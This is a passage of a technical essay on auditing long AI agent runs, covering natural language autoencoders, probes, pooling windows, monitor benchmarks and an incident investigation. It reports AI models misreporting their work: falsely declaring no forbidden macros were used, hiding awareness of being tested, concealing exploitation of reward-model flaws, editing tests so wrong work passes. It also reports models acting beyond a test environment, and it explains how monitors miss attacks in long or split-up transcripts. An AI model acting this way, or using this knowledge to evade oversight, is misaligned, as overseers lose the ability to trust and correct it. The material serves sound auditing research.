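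Untrained copies produce nonsense, because a language model isn't trained to take activations from its own later layers in place of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This recovered 30% to 40% of the variance in activations, and joint training raised the figure to between 60% and 80%.

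The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle use a code. To check for this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

The researchers also checked whether the descriptions matter for what the model does. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of one token in the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activation at that token made the model give odd numbers much more often. The behavior itself,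 however, depended on small details of the prompt.

Two other cases are closer to what an auditor would encounter. In a training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro although its instructions forbade them, and added a variable to the script declaring that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the written output never mentioned. Someone reading the script could have caught the false declaration, so the NLA added only a likely purpose.

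In the other case, the descriptions pointed towards a more innocent explanation. Opus 4.6 used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The transcript alone might suggest deliberate concealment. The NLA descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model had worked out the answer in advance.

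### Suspecting a test without writing so

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Auditors usually detect such recognition from the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. The same signs appeared in under 1% of ordinary conversations with users. In the destructive-action test, the model never wrote down its suspicion.

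To get these percentages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls. A second model graded the 50 descriptions, and a transcript counted if at least one of them mentioned being tested. If the 50 tokens were independent, a rate of 26% of transcripts would mean that only about 0.6% of the descriptions mentioned a test. So the figure does not mean that the model was thinking about being tested a quarter of the time.

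Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers looked at whether the percentages moved when they should:

- Signs of suspicion were more common in tests than in real use. They appeared in over 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never voiced a suspicion. Among 50 internal coding transcripts, the NLA flagged two, and both were conversations about designing tests.
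- Pushing the activations towards a direction associated with being tested raised the percentage on all six tests they tried, and pushing the other way lowered it.
- Rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic never raised the percentage and often lowered it, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The second check is probably the most important. A verbalizer copied from Opus 4.6 can also recognize SWE-bench problems, and it might identify one from traces in the activation that the original model had never put together. The third check can't rule this out, because more realistic prompts would also keep the verbalizer from recognizing the problem. The second check changed the activations without changing the prompt, and the descriptions still changed. This shows that the descriptions depend on something inside the model, but not that it is a belief.

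The method also missed suspicions that the model expressed openly. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the model's written reasoning than in the NLA's descriptions. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small part of a response of several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion often omitted it. An auditor who finds no sign of suspicion in the descriptions should therefore not conclude that there was none.

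### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help in a complete audit. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. It had learned from fabricated documents that the reward models used to score AI answers share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to hide this. An auditing agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use a set of tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting known flaws in the scoring.

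Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on general text revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. In a typical successful audit with an NLA, the auditor got the model to display one of its habits, and the NLA's descriptions identified the habit as a known bias of reward models.

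An auditor that could search the model's first round of training data did well without any internal tool. Searching for "reward model" led it to the fabricated documents almost at once, and adding an NLA gave no benefit. So reading text worked better than reading activations when the right text was available. NLAs did help when the auditor had all the training data, because it then tended to search the wrong part.

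Success also depended on which layer the NLA read, and an auditor would not know the right one in advance. The NLA that worked read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs at a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. The auditor could also question this model as often as it liked, unlike an auditor examining the record of a finished run. Karvonen and colleagues found that NLAs were no better than the transcript for predicting how a change to a prompt would affect behavior.

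### Invented details

The main objection to NLAs is that the verbalizer's descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which more training does not reduce. For example, the verbalizer falsely described a passage on Korean historical records as mentioning a source called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. An auditor can check that claim against the transcript, but not a claim that the billing agent was "trying to get around the test", which is the kind of claim an auditor would use an NLA for.

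Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used passages of general text to look for signs that separate true claims from false ones in the NLA's descriptions. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to judge a single claim by. In practice they rely on repetition. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several of those positions were more likely to be true. They therefore advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens.

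The advice to look for repeated claims is sensible, but the descriptions are not independent, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations and the same verbalizer describes them all. If the verbalizer tends to describe any edit of a test as cheating, it will do so at every token of the edit. The researchers also measured the value of repetition only for claims about the text, and have to assume that it carries over to claims about the model's thinking. For the billing run, a better check would be to compare the descriptions with those for a few edits known to be legitimate.

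### Choosing which tokens to describe

Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of the billing run at one layer would produce

$$400{,}000 \times 500 = 200 \text{ million tokens}.$$

A person who could read the transcript in twenty hours would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to read the descriptions at the same pace. Another model could read them instead, but even producing them is a problem because the verbalizer is as large as the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and the billing run is forty times that length.

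Random sampling is cheap but finds only what is common. Fifty descriptions come to 25,000 tokens, and the chance that one of the fifty falls on the 40 tokens of the edit at turn 212 is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{40}{400{,}000}\right)^{50} \approx 0.5\% .$$

The auditor would need about 30,000 descriptions for a 95% chance. Sampling suits a lasting condition, such as an agent suspecting throughout a run that it is being tested. It also takes a lot of compute across many runs, since fifty descriptions for each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned would total about 12 trillion tokens.

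Auditors mostly use the text to help choose which tokens to describe. In the arithmetic case, the important token was the one where the model stated its answer. In the audit of the hidden motive, mentions of reward models were most frequent at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Describing one such token for each of the 600 turns of the billing run would take 300,000 tokens, fewer than the transcript contains. However, that position was informative in a chatbot trained to have an obsession, and it may be less informative in a coding agent.

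If a reader or a probe has already found turn 212, the auditor can select just the 40 tokens of the edit, the 40 before it and 40 from the agent's final report. Five descriptions of each of these 120 tokens, to see which claims recur, again total 300,000 tokens. Used this way, the NLA helps to interpret the edit, but something else has to find it first.

### What internal evidence added to the 2026 incident reports

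Anthropic's investigation of its four incidents is a rare case of researchers applying NLAs to very long agent runs. The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models were wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access. The runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Claude Mythos 5's run contains 1,881 actions, about three times the number of turns in the billing run, and was compacted twice.

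In July 2026, Anthropic stated that the models appeared to believe they were attacking simulated targets, based on their written reasoning. It withdrew the claim in September, writing that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the models' own statements. This is probably the clearest example of the written record misleading an auditor.

However, most of the evidence that changed Anthropic's mind came from outside the models. The investigators questioned Mythos 5 at different points in the run and showed the tool outputs, one at a time, to separate copies of it. The table compares two results from these tests with one from the T-lens, a tool that measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

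| What Anthropic measured in Mythos 5 | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs read as signs of a real system | 1% during the run | 79% when shown separately |
| Answers admitting possible real harm | 13% to an ordinary question | 27% if told the answer was private |
| Tokens with internal signs of doubt, such as "perhaps" | 11.6% where the reasoning called the environment simulated | 8.2% in a control |

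The investigators also edited the run and let the model continue from there. At one decision point, they added evidence that the environment was real. The share of continuations that acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went on to act outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from taking its original route. This is strong evidence that the stated belief did not control the behavior, and the investigators obtained it without reading activations. They did need access to the model, which an auditor with only a transcript would not have.

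The NLA results are weaker. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real, while the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. Anthropic gives a control for the T-lens but not for this figure. Some of the example descriptions only call a page or a database "real", which could reflect how genuine it looked rather than what the model had concluded about it.

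The investigators then applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which the model had described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. They counted an answer as showing rationalization if the NLA's descriptions of at least ten tokens indicated it in at least three of five repetitions. Only 103 answers, or 4%, met this standard. Anthropic points out a harmless explanation even for these. The model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only repeat what is already plain from the text.

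A second model, used only for research inside the company, provided a partial control. In 210 answers it wrote that it would stop if its target were real, then continued anyway. Ten of these answers showed rationalization by the same standard. Answers in which it accepted that the target was real and stopped showed no reliable sign of rationalization. But those answers contained no argument for continuing, so they cannot rule out the harmless explanation. A better control would be an honest argument for continuing when continuing is fine.

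Anthropic says this evidence is inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggests that the models' statements did not reflect their internal state. It trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking is reasonable even after the mistake in July, because the investigators corrected the mistake mainly by testing the model's statements against its behavior. The internal evidence supported the same conclusion but added little.

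### What has changed since December 2025

In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was moving away from fully reverse-engineering networks and towards solving practical safety problems, with measurable tasks to check progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team changed direction partly because of the limits of its tools. In a passage that Henry quotes, it writes that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve agents, complex environments and long reasoning.

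A year later, developers do use internal tools on such behavior. Google and Anthropic have put probes into their products, and Anthropic has used NLAs in pre-release audits of two models and in its incident investigation. Lindsey describes a shift at Anthropic much like DeepMind's. The team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand networks completely. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misconduct that a model does not put into words and finding its cause.

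Investigators are still far from using these tools routinely, though. Henry searched METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's 51 pages on it for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of these words in either. Investigators who did look inside the models, such as those at Anthropic, were still unsure how to interpret what they found. DeepMind's judgment therefore holds in a milder form. Researchers can now apply internal tools to long agent runs, but they can rarely settle a question with the results alone.

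*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends what the DeepMind team calls method minimalism: researchers should start with the simplest methods, including reading a model's written reasoning, and design new ones only after those have failed. In the billing run, an auditor would first read the turns around 212 and compare the old test with the new one. If the model is still available, the auditor could then ask it about the edit, or remove the failing test from its context and see whether it still makes the change. The auditor would describe activations only if the agent's purpose was still in doubt and mattered enough to justify the effort.

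## What each resolution loses, and which audit questions it can answer

Reading the turns around 212 works once the auditor knows that turn 212 matters. To find it among 600 turns, they will probably start with something coarser than the full transcript, such as a list of phase labels or one probe score per turn. Whether the edit is still visible at that resolution depends on how long the behavior lasts compared with the stretch of transcript each label or score covers, and on whether the auditor has kept the finer detail.

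### What an average throws away

Suppose a probe gives eight tokens in a row the scores 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0. Averaging them in pairs gives 0, 4, 0, 0. A second round gives 2 and 0, and a third gives 1. Eight scores of 1 would also average to 1, so an auditor who sees only the final number cannot tell a strong signal at one token from a weak signal at all of them.

Averaging each pair loses no information if the auditor also records half the difference between its left and right members.

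| Round | Averages | Half-differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0, −4, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | −2, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Adding a half-difference to its average gives the left number of the pair, and subtracting it gives the right one. From the last row, 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 − 1 = 0. From the row above, 2 + (−2) = 0 and 2 − (−2) = 4, and one more round restores the original eight scores. This method is called the Haar transform. The final average and the seven half-differences make eight numbers, as many as the original scores, so information is lost only when someone drops the half-differences.

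Keeping the half-differences saves no storage, but it can reduce how much the auditor has to read. Their signs show which side is larger in each round, so the auditor can trace the final average back to the 8 through the left half, then the right pair, then the right token. The auditor still has to decide whether to look below an average of 1, and the size of the largest half-difference is a better guide for that decision than the average.

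Der and colleagues trained a nested SAE that keeps two levels in a similar way, with little loss of accuracy. Its error on turn means was 0.116, compared with 0.097 for an SAE trained only on turn means.

The data processing inequality limits what an auditor can recover from a summary alone. The summary has at most as much information about an event as the record it came from, and no calculation that uses only the summary can add more. A better judge model cannot find the edit at turn 212 in a list of phase labels that leaves it out. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) demonstrates this limit directly. Monitors had to sort agent sessions into two classes, and in one condition the transcripts they saw followed the same distribution in both classes. Their accuracy in that condition stayed at chance (49.6% to 50.3%), whether a session had 2 turns or 64.

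The inequality describes what an ideal reader could do, but a real reader may do better with less text. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paranoid Monitors* on an agent that reads a user's emails and repays friends the user owes. A monitor rated each transcript from 1 to 5 for suspicion. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read whole transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, it gave malicious and innocent ones nearly the same average score. In a second design, one model call copied the relevant facts into a short ledger and another judged only the ledger. The average scores for malicious and innocent transcripts then stayed more than 1.5 points apart for most kinds of misconduct.

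The ledger still sometimes hid that the payments formed a malicious pattern, because it had to use neutral wording. The wording had to be neutral partly because some monitors refused to assess certain payments.

A summary can avoid much of this problem by keeping links to its sources. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules to group the contents of a coding session into a graph of behaviors, each with a demand, the agent's actions and its response. Every behavior links to the original text. Eight models were usually better at identifying decisions that a user should check, and at locating the evidence, with this graph than with the raw material. On real sessions, most scores rose by only single digits on a hundred-point scale.

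### Brief and spread-out signals

How badly an average treats a signal can be worked out for a simple case. Take a turn of $T = 1{,}000$ tokens, where the probe's score at each token is independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real probe. If a signal adds $s$ to the scores of $m$ neighbouring tokens, its size relative to the remaining noise is

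$$\frac{s\,m}{\sqrt{T}}\ \text{ in the mean over the turn}, \qquad s\sqrt{m}\ \text{ in a window of exactly those } m \text{ tokens}.$$

A signal of 5 on each of 10 tokens, averaged over a 1,000-token turn, is $50/\sqrt{1000} \approx 1.6$ noise units. About one clean turn in 18 would score that high by chance, which is more than thirty turns in a run as long as the billing run. Averaged over only the 10 tokens that carry it, the same signal is $5\sqrt{10} \approx 16$ noise units.

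Searching all 991 windows makes a high score from noise alone more likely. The largest of 1,000 noise values is usually estimated as $\sqrt{2\ln 1000} \approx 3.7$. This is slightly high, since fewer than one clean turn in nine would have a window above it. A score of 16 is far above this estimate.

By contrast, a signal of 0.3 on every token is easy to detect in the mean, where it comes to $0.3\sqrt{1000} \approx 9.5$ noise units. It is hard to detect from the highest single-token score, which it raises only from about 3.2 to 3.5, about as much as that score varies between clean turns.

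| Pooling rule | 5 on 10 tokens | 0.3 on all 1,000 tokens | Noise alone rarely exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the turn | 1.6 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Highest 10-token window | 16 | Raises the score by 0.95 | 3.7 |
| Highest single token | About 6.5 | Raises the score by 0.3 | 3.7 |

The best window is therefore as long as the signal. An auditor who does not know the signal's length in advance should use several window widths and set a threshold for each. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the mean missed almost all the attacks hidden in long prompts and the ten-token windows caught most of them, which fits the first column.

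Real token scores are correlated, which hurts wide averages most. Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9, which falls by the same factor with each further token. Averaging the 1,000 tokens then reduces the noise only as much as averaging about 53 independent ones would. The spread-out signal drops from 9.5 noise units to 2.2, while the brief signal in its own window drops from 16 to 5.9. In the worst case, every token in a turn shares the same error, perhaps because the probe reacts to the turn's topic, such as software tests. Averaging within the turn does not reduce this error. An auditor should therefore measure the noise on comparable clean turns rather than calculate it from the number of tokens.

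### Evidence that is harmless in pieces

Some misconduct produces no high-scoring token and no raised average, because each step is acceptable by itself. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email. The email contains an instruction to send a summary of the user's flights to another address, and the agent does so. Looking up flights and sending an email are both ordinary actions. The problem is where the information went, which a reader can see only by connecting the steps.

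They sorted records from LongSafety, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, by the kind of evidence that made them unsafe. Evidence was "sparse" if at most three passages in a longer, otherwise harmless text revealed the problem. It was "delayed" if an early clue mattered only because of something at least four turns later, and "compositional" if no passage was unsafe on its own. The table gives the percentage of unsafe records that each method caught, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the underlying model.

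| Method | Sparse | Delayed | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 28.2 | 23.2 | 20.7 |
| Model fine-tuned on safety labels | 44.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| MAGE, which updates a short memory as it reads | 50.2 | 35.8 | 33.2 |
| TRACE | 61.3 | 63.1 | 60.6 |

MAGE does fairly well when evidence is sparse but loses much of its advantage in other cases. It selects what to store before it's clear what will matter, so an early clue may be gone by the time its consequence appears. TRACE compresses the whole record into 16 vectors, then judges the original text together with those vectors, so it never depends on the compressed version alone.

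The vectors seem to carry information about the particular record. On another benchmark, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 82.5% when Hong and colleagues swapped them for the vectors of a different record with the same label and a similar length. TRACE still missed nearly four in ten unsafe LongSafety records, including sparse ones, and every method had a limit of 32,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the length of the billing run.

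### Six questions at five resolutions

The table applies these points to the six audit questions. Each column heading names the unit that an answer refers to, so a model that reads every word of a run but returns one verdict belongs under "whole run".

| Question | Token | Block (32 tokens) | Turn | Phase | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Good for brief acts; faint lasting signals stay within the noise | Good for brief acts, with less noise than single tokens | Good for conduct that fills the turn; may dilute a short act | Poor for single acts, fair for lasting conduct | Poor for single acts, good for conduct throughout |
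| Location | Exact, but one odd token can mislead | Good: points to about a sentence | Good: leaves about 667 tokens to read | Fair: leaves tens of thousands of tokens | None: one value has no position |
| Character | Poor: a word shows no strategy | Poor: a sentence shows tone at most | Good for a single step of the work | Good: shows the order of the work | Fair: shows proportions but not order |
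| Cause | Closest to the computation, but with too many links to check | Fair: shows possible routes without proving them | Fair: strong links are more reliable than missing ones | Untested: errors may grow with each level | Only by comparing runs with and without a change |
| Hidden state | Good at chosen tokens, but descriptions contain invented details | Good if the block is about as long as the state | Fair: keeps lasting states and dilutes short ones | Doubtful: the subject of the work dominates | Fair: shows how common a state is across runs |
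| Absence | Fair: covers every token, but only for what the detector recognizes | Fair: a random sample limits the rate | Fair: the same, with more context and more reading | Poor: a main label omits side activities | Poor: a clean summary may have left the event out |

The best evidence suggests that whole-run verdicts become less reliable for detecting attacks as transcripts grow longer. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger added ordinary coding work around transcripts in which an AI maliciously disables a firewall. With 800,000 harmless tokens in front, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the attack 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. Attacks in the middle were the hardest to detect. With 500,000 tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5% for a model without extended reasoning, though Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better.

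Having the monitor judge the run at several points helped, because one check then came soon after the attack. This gets finer-grained answers from the same monitor. Reminding it after each tool call what to look for also helped with obvious attacks, but not with subtle ones that had 300,000 tokens on either side.

Coarser answers about where a run went wrong are somewhat easier to get right, so an auditor who reports "somewhere around turn 212" will be right somewhat more often than one who names the exact turn. The method that Zhang and colleagues built for failed runs found the exact step in under a quarter of cases, but came within five steps in 37.4% and named the responsible role, such as planner or executor, in 51.1%. The result for roles is only a modest improvement on the 40.3% that would come from always naming the most common role for each type of task. The students who labelled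 the runs also agreed more often on a range of five steps (50.3% of pairs) and on the role (66.1%) than on the exact step (about 40%).

Judging the character of an agent's work requires units wider than a token. In Der and colleagues' tests, turn-averaged features described a turn better than token-level features did, but were worse at identifying it. Phases also show the order of the work. After setting aside operational phases, Pilditch and colleagues found that their research agent cycled between building and testing, and between writing and reviewing, but had no comparable cycle of proposing and comparing ideas. A token count for the whole run would have shown that writing and reviewing took up most of the effort, but not that the agent kept going back and forth between them.

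*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) also supports using wider units to judge whether a run is going well. It compares features that summarize an agent's behavior across steps with features that measure the consistency of ten decisions sampled at a single step. Used alone, the cross-step features predicted better on two sets of web tasks. The single-step features added information on only one of the two and took more computation.

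Evidence on causes and hidden states is more limited. Der and colleagues tested turn-level causal links only in conversations of up to six turns, and no one seems to have tested phase-level links. For hidden states, the best window length depended on whether the model was keeping a secret word, which showed up briefly, or inventing a value over a longer passage.

### An audit from coarse to fine

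No single resolution in the table can answer every audit question, so an auditor would move between them. An audit of the 400,000-token billing run could go as follows. The flag counts and success rates are assumptions for illustration, because nobody has measured them on such a run.

1. Score all 600 turns and flag the 30 most suspicious.
2. Divide those 30 turns, which contain about 20,000 tokens, into 625 blocks of 32 tokens. Score the blocks and flag 25.
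3. Read the 25 blocks closely. They contain 800 tokens, or 0.2% of the run.

Suppose the turn scores catch 90% of the events that matter, the block scores catch 90% of those that remain, and a careful reader recognizes 95% of the events in front of them. The procedure then finds

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 77\%$$

of events and misses nearly a quarter, although each stage looks reliable on its own. If an agent misbehaves twice and the two events are independent, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%.

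Multiplying the rates is correct only if the 90% for blocks was measured on events that survived the first stage. If the auditor measured all three rates separately on the same set of events, the combined rate could be anywhere from 75%, if each stage misses different events, to 90%, if the misses overlap as much as possible.

Turn averages can miss a short signal, so the first stage should also score shorter windows. Suppose the 40 tokens of the edit at turn 212 each have a signal of 1, with the same independent noise as before. Averaged over a 667-token turn, the signal is about 1.5 noise units. A turn needs about 1.6 to be among the top 30 of 600, so turn 212 would make the list a little less than half the time. In a 40-token window, the signal would be 6.3 noise units. Giving 15 of the 30 places to the turns with the highest window scores and 15 to those with the highest averages would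 cover both short signals and signals spread across a turn.

Using few stages and keeping many candidates at each also helps. Repeatedly halving the run down to a 32-token block takes about 14 rounds, and an event with a 90% chance of surviving each round has only a 23% chance of surviving them all. This may be one reason the halving method did so badly in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, since a wrong choice in an early round permanently discards half of the remaining transcript.

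The assumed 90% may be too high. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a January 2026 test of language models as monitors, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. If the first stage missed 70% of events, the whole procedure would find only 26% of them.

A rate measured on short transcripts can also be badly wrong for long ones. In *The Oversight Gap*, two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results showed no sign of this drop. The auditor therefore has to measure each stage's rate on transcripts as long as the run being audited.

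Reading 800 tokens takes less than three minutes, but a block of 32 tokens rarely makes sense by itself. A changed rounding check might look like a correction to someone who has not seen the instruction it violates. Reading the full turn around each flagged block would take up to 50 minutes, still far less than the twenty hours needed to read the whole run.

### What a clean sample shows

If the auditor finds nothing wrong in the flagged blocks, the agent may have behaved well, or the detector may have looked for the wrong thing. To learn about the rest of the run, the auditor can also read blocks chosen at random, regardless of their scores.

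The run has 12,500 blocks of 32 tokens. If the auditor reads 300 random blocks and finds no misconduct, the highest rate $p$ that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 1\%.$$

Up to about 125 of the 12,500 blocks could still contain misconduct. This limit is useful for a habit that runs through the whole transcript, such as flattering the user, but almost useless for a single act, because a sample of 300 blocks has only a 2.4% chance of including any particular one. The edit at turn 212 is 40 tokens long and would usually fall across two blocks, which raises the chance of sampling at least part of it to about 5%. To be 95% sure of including one particular block, the auditor would have to read 95% of the run.

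Two other conditions weaken the limit:

- The reader has to recognize misconduct when they see it. If they notice only 80% of the bad blocks they read, the limit rises from 125 blocks to about 156.
- The misconduct has to be visible within a block. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the agent splits a forbidden payment of \$9,500 into three of \$3,100. A reader could see each payment separately and find nothing wrong with any of them.

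More context helps with both, but it adds a lot of reading time. Reading the 300 blocks alone takes about half an hour, while reading the roughly 236 full turns they would fall in would take nearly eight hours.

Auditors need to read a random sample of unflagged blocks because reading only the flagged ones cannot show what the detector missed. Suppose 25 blocks are flagged, and the auditor finds that five are bad and 20 are false alarms. The auditor still knows nothing about the 12,475 unflagged blocks. If a random sample of 300 of those contains one bad block, the best estimate is that the detector missed about 42 and caught only one bad block in nine. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single finding, which is compatible with anything from 1 to about 230 missed blocks. Even with a rough estimate, the auditor would know not to report that the run contained only five problems.

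The auditor also needs to read flagged blocks, because a random sample would probably miss the edit at turn 212, while a good detector could rank it near the top. The auditor should keep the flagged results separate from the random sample's, because flagged blocks are selected for looking suspicious and can't be used to estimate how common misconduct is in the run.

A third way to check a detector is to plant known misconduct. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic test the monitors that watch their own agents on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. In ordinary operation, humans review the activity that the monitors flag.

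Natural examples of misconduct are often too rare to use instead of planted ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) graded transcripts by hand to find agents that had got hold of the correct answers. It found very few cases outside one benchmark where every task exposed the code, so it added synthetic ones. But a rate measured on synthetic cases holds only for misconduct that resembles what someone thought to plant.

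### No benchmark yet has both kinds of signal at full length

The calculations above predict that a method can be excellent at detecting brief misconduct and useless at detecting misconduct spread across a run, or the reverse. Testing this would require a benchmark with both kinds in runs of several hundred thousand tokens. No such benchmark seems to exist, although several existing ones have part of what is needed.

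Yang and colleagues come closest. They planted four kinds of violation in the payment task, including a payment to an address with one wrong letter and the large payment split into three. They added harmless email and file searches to lengthen the transcripts, and placed the violations at the beginning, middle or end. But even the split payment consists of three brief acts rather than a faint change in everything the agent does.

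There is also some doubt about how the longest transcripts with split payments were built. The originals typically had 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, so at least 40% of a transcript stretched to 50,000 tokens should be added material. The reported share is 53% to 58% for the other three kinds of violation, but only 6% for split payments.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) covers a more gradual kind of misconduct. It pairs 108 agent runs that drift away from their task with 108 that start the same way but stay on task. The pairing is a good control, but the runs average only 4.92 steps.

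| Work | What the monitor has to find | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One wrong payment, or one split into three | Just over 50,000 tokens |
| Martin and Roger | A short attack | Over 800,000 tokens |
| *Beyond Suspicious Steps* | Drift from a marked step onwards | 4.92 steps on average |
| Hong and colleagues | Sparse, delayed or compositional evidence, sorted but not planted | Up to 32,000 tokens |

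Only Martin and Roger test transcripts as long as the billing run, and they leave attacks spread over the whole context to future work. The monitors in all four tests read only the text, so none compares a summary with a turn-averaged SAE or a probe.

A suitable benchmark could adapt a run like the billing run into three versions. In the first, the agent would severely weaken a single test. In the second, it would slightly loosen thirty tests, so that the software accepted the same wrong prices. In the third, it would make only legitimate changes to tests. Researchers would need each version at perhaps 4,000, 40,000 and 400,000 tokens, with the agent's activations saved during the run so that every method could use the same material.
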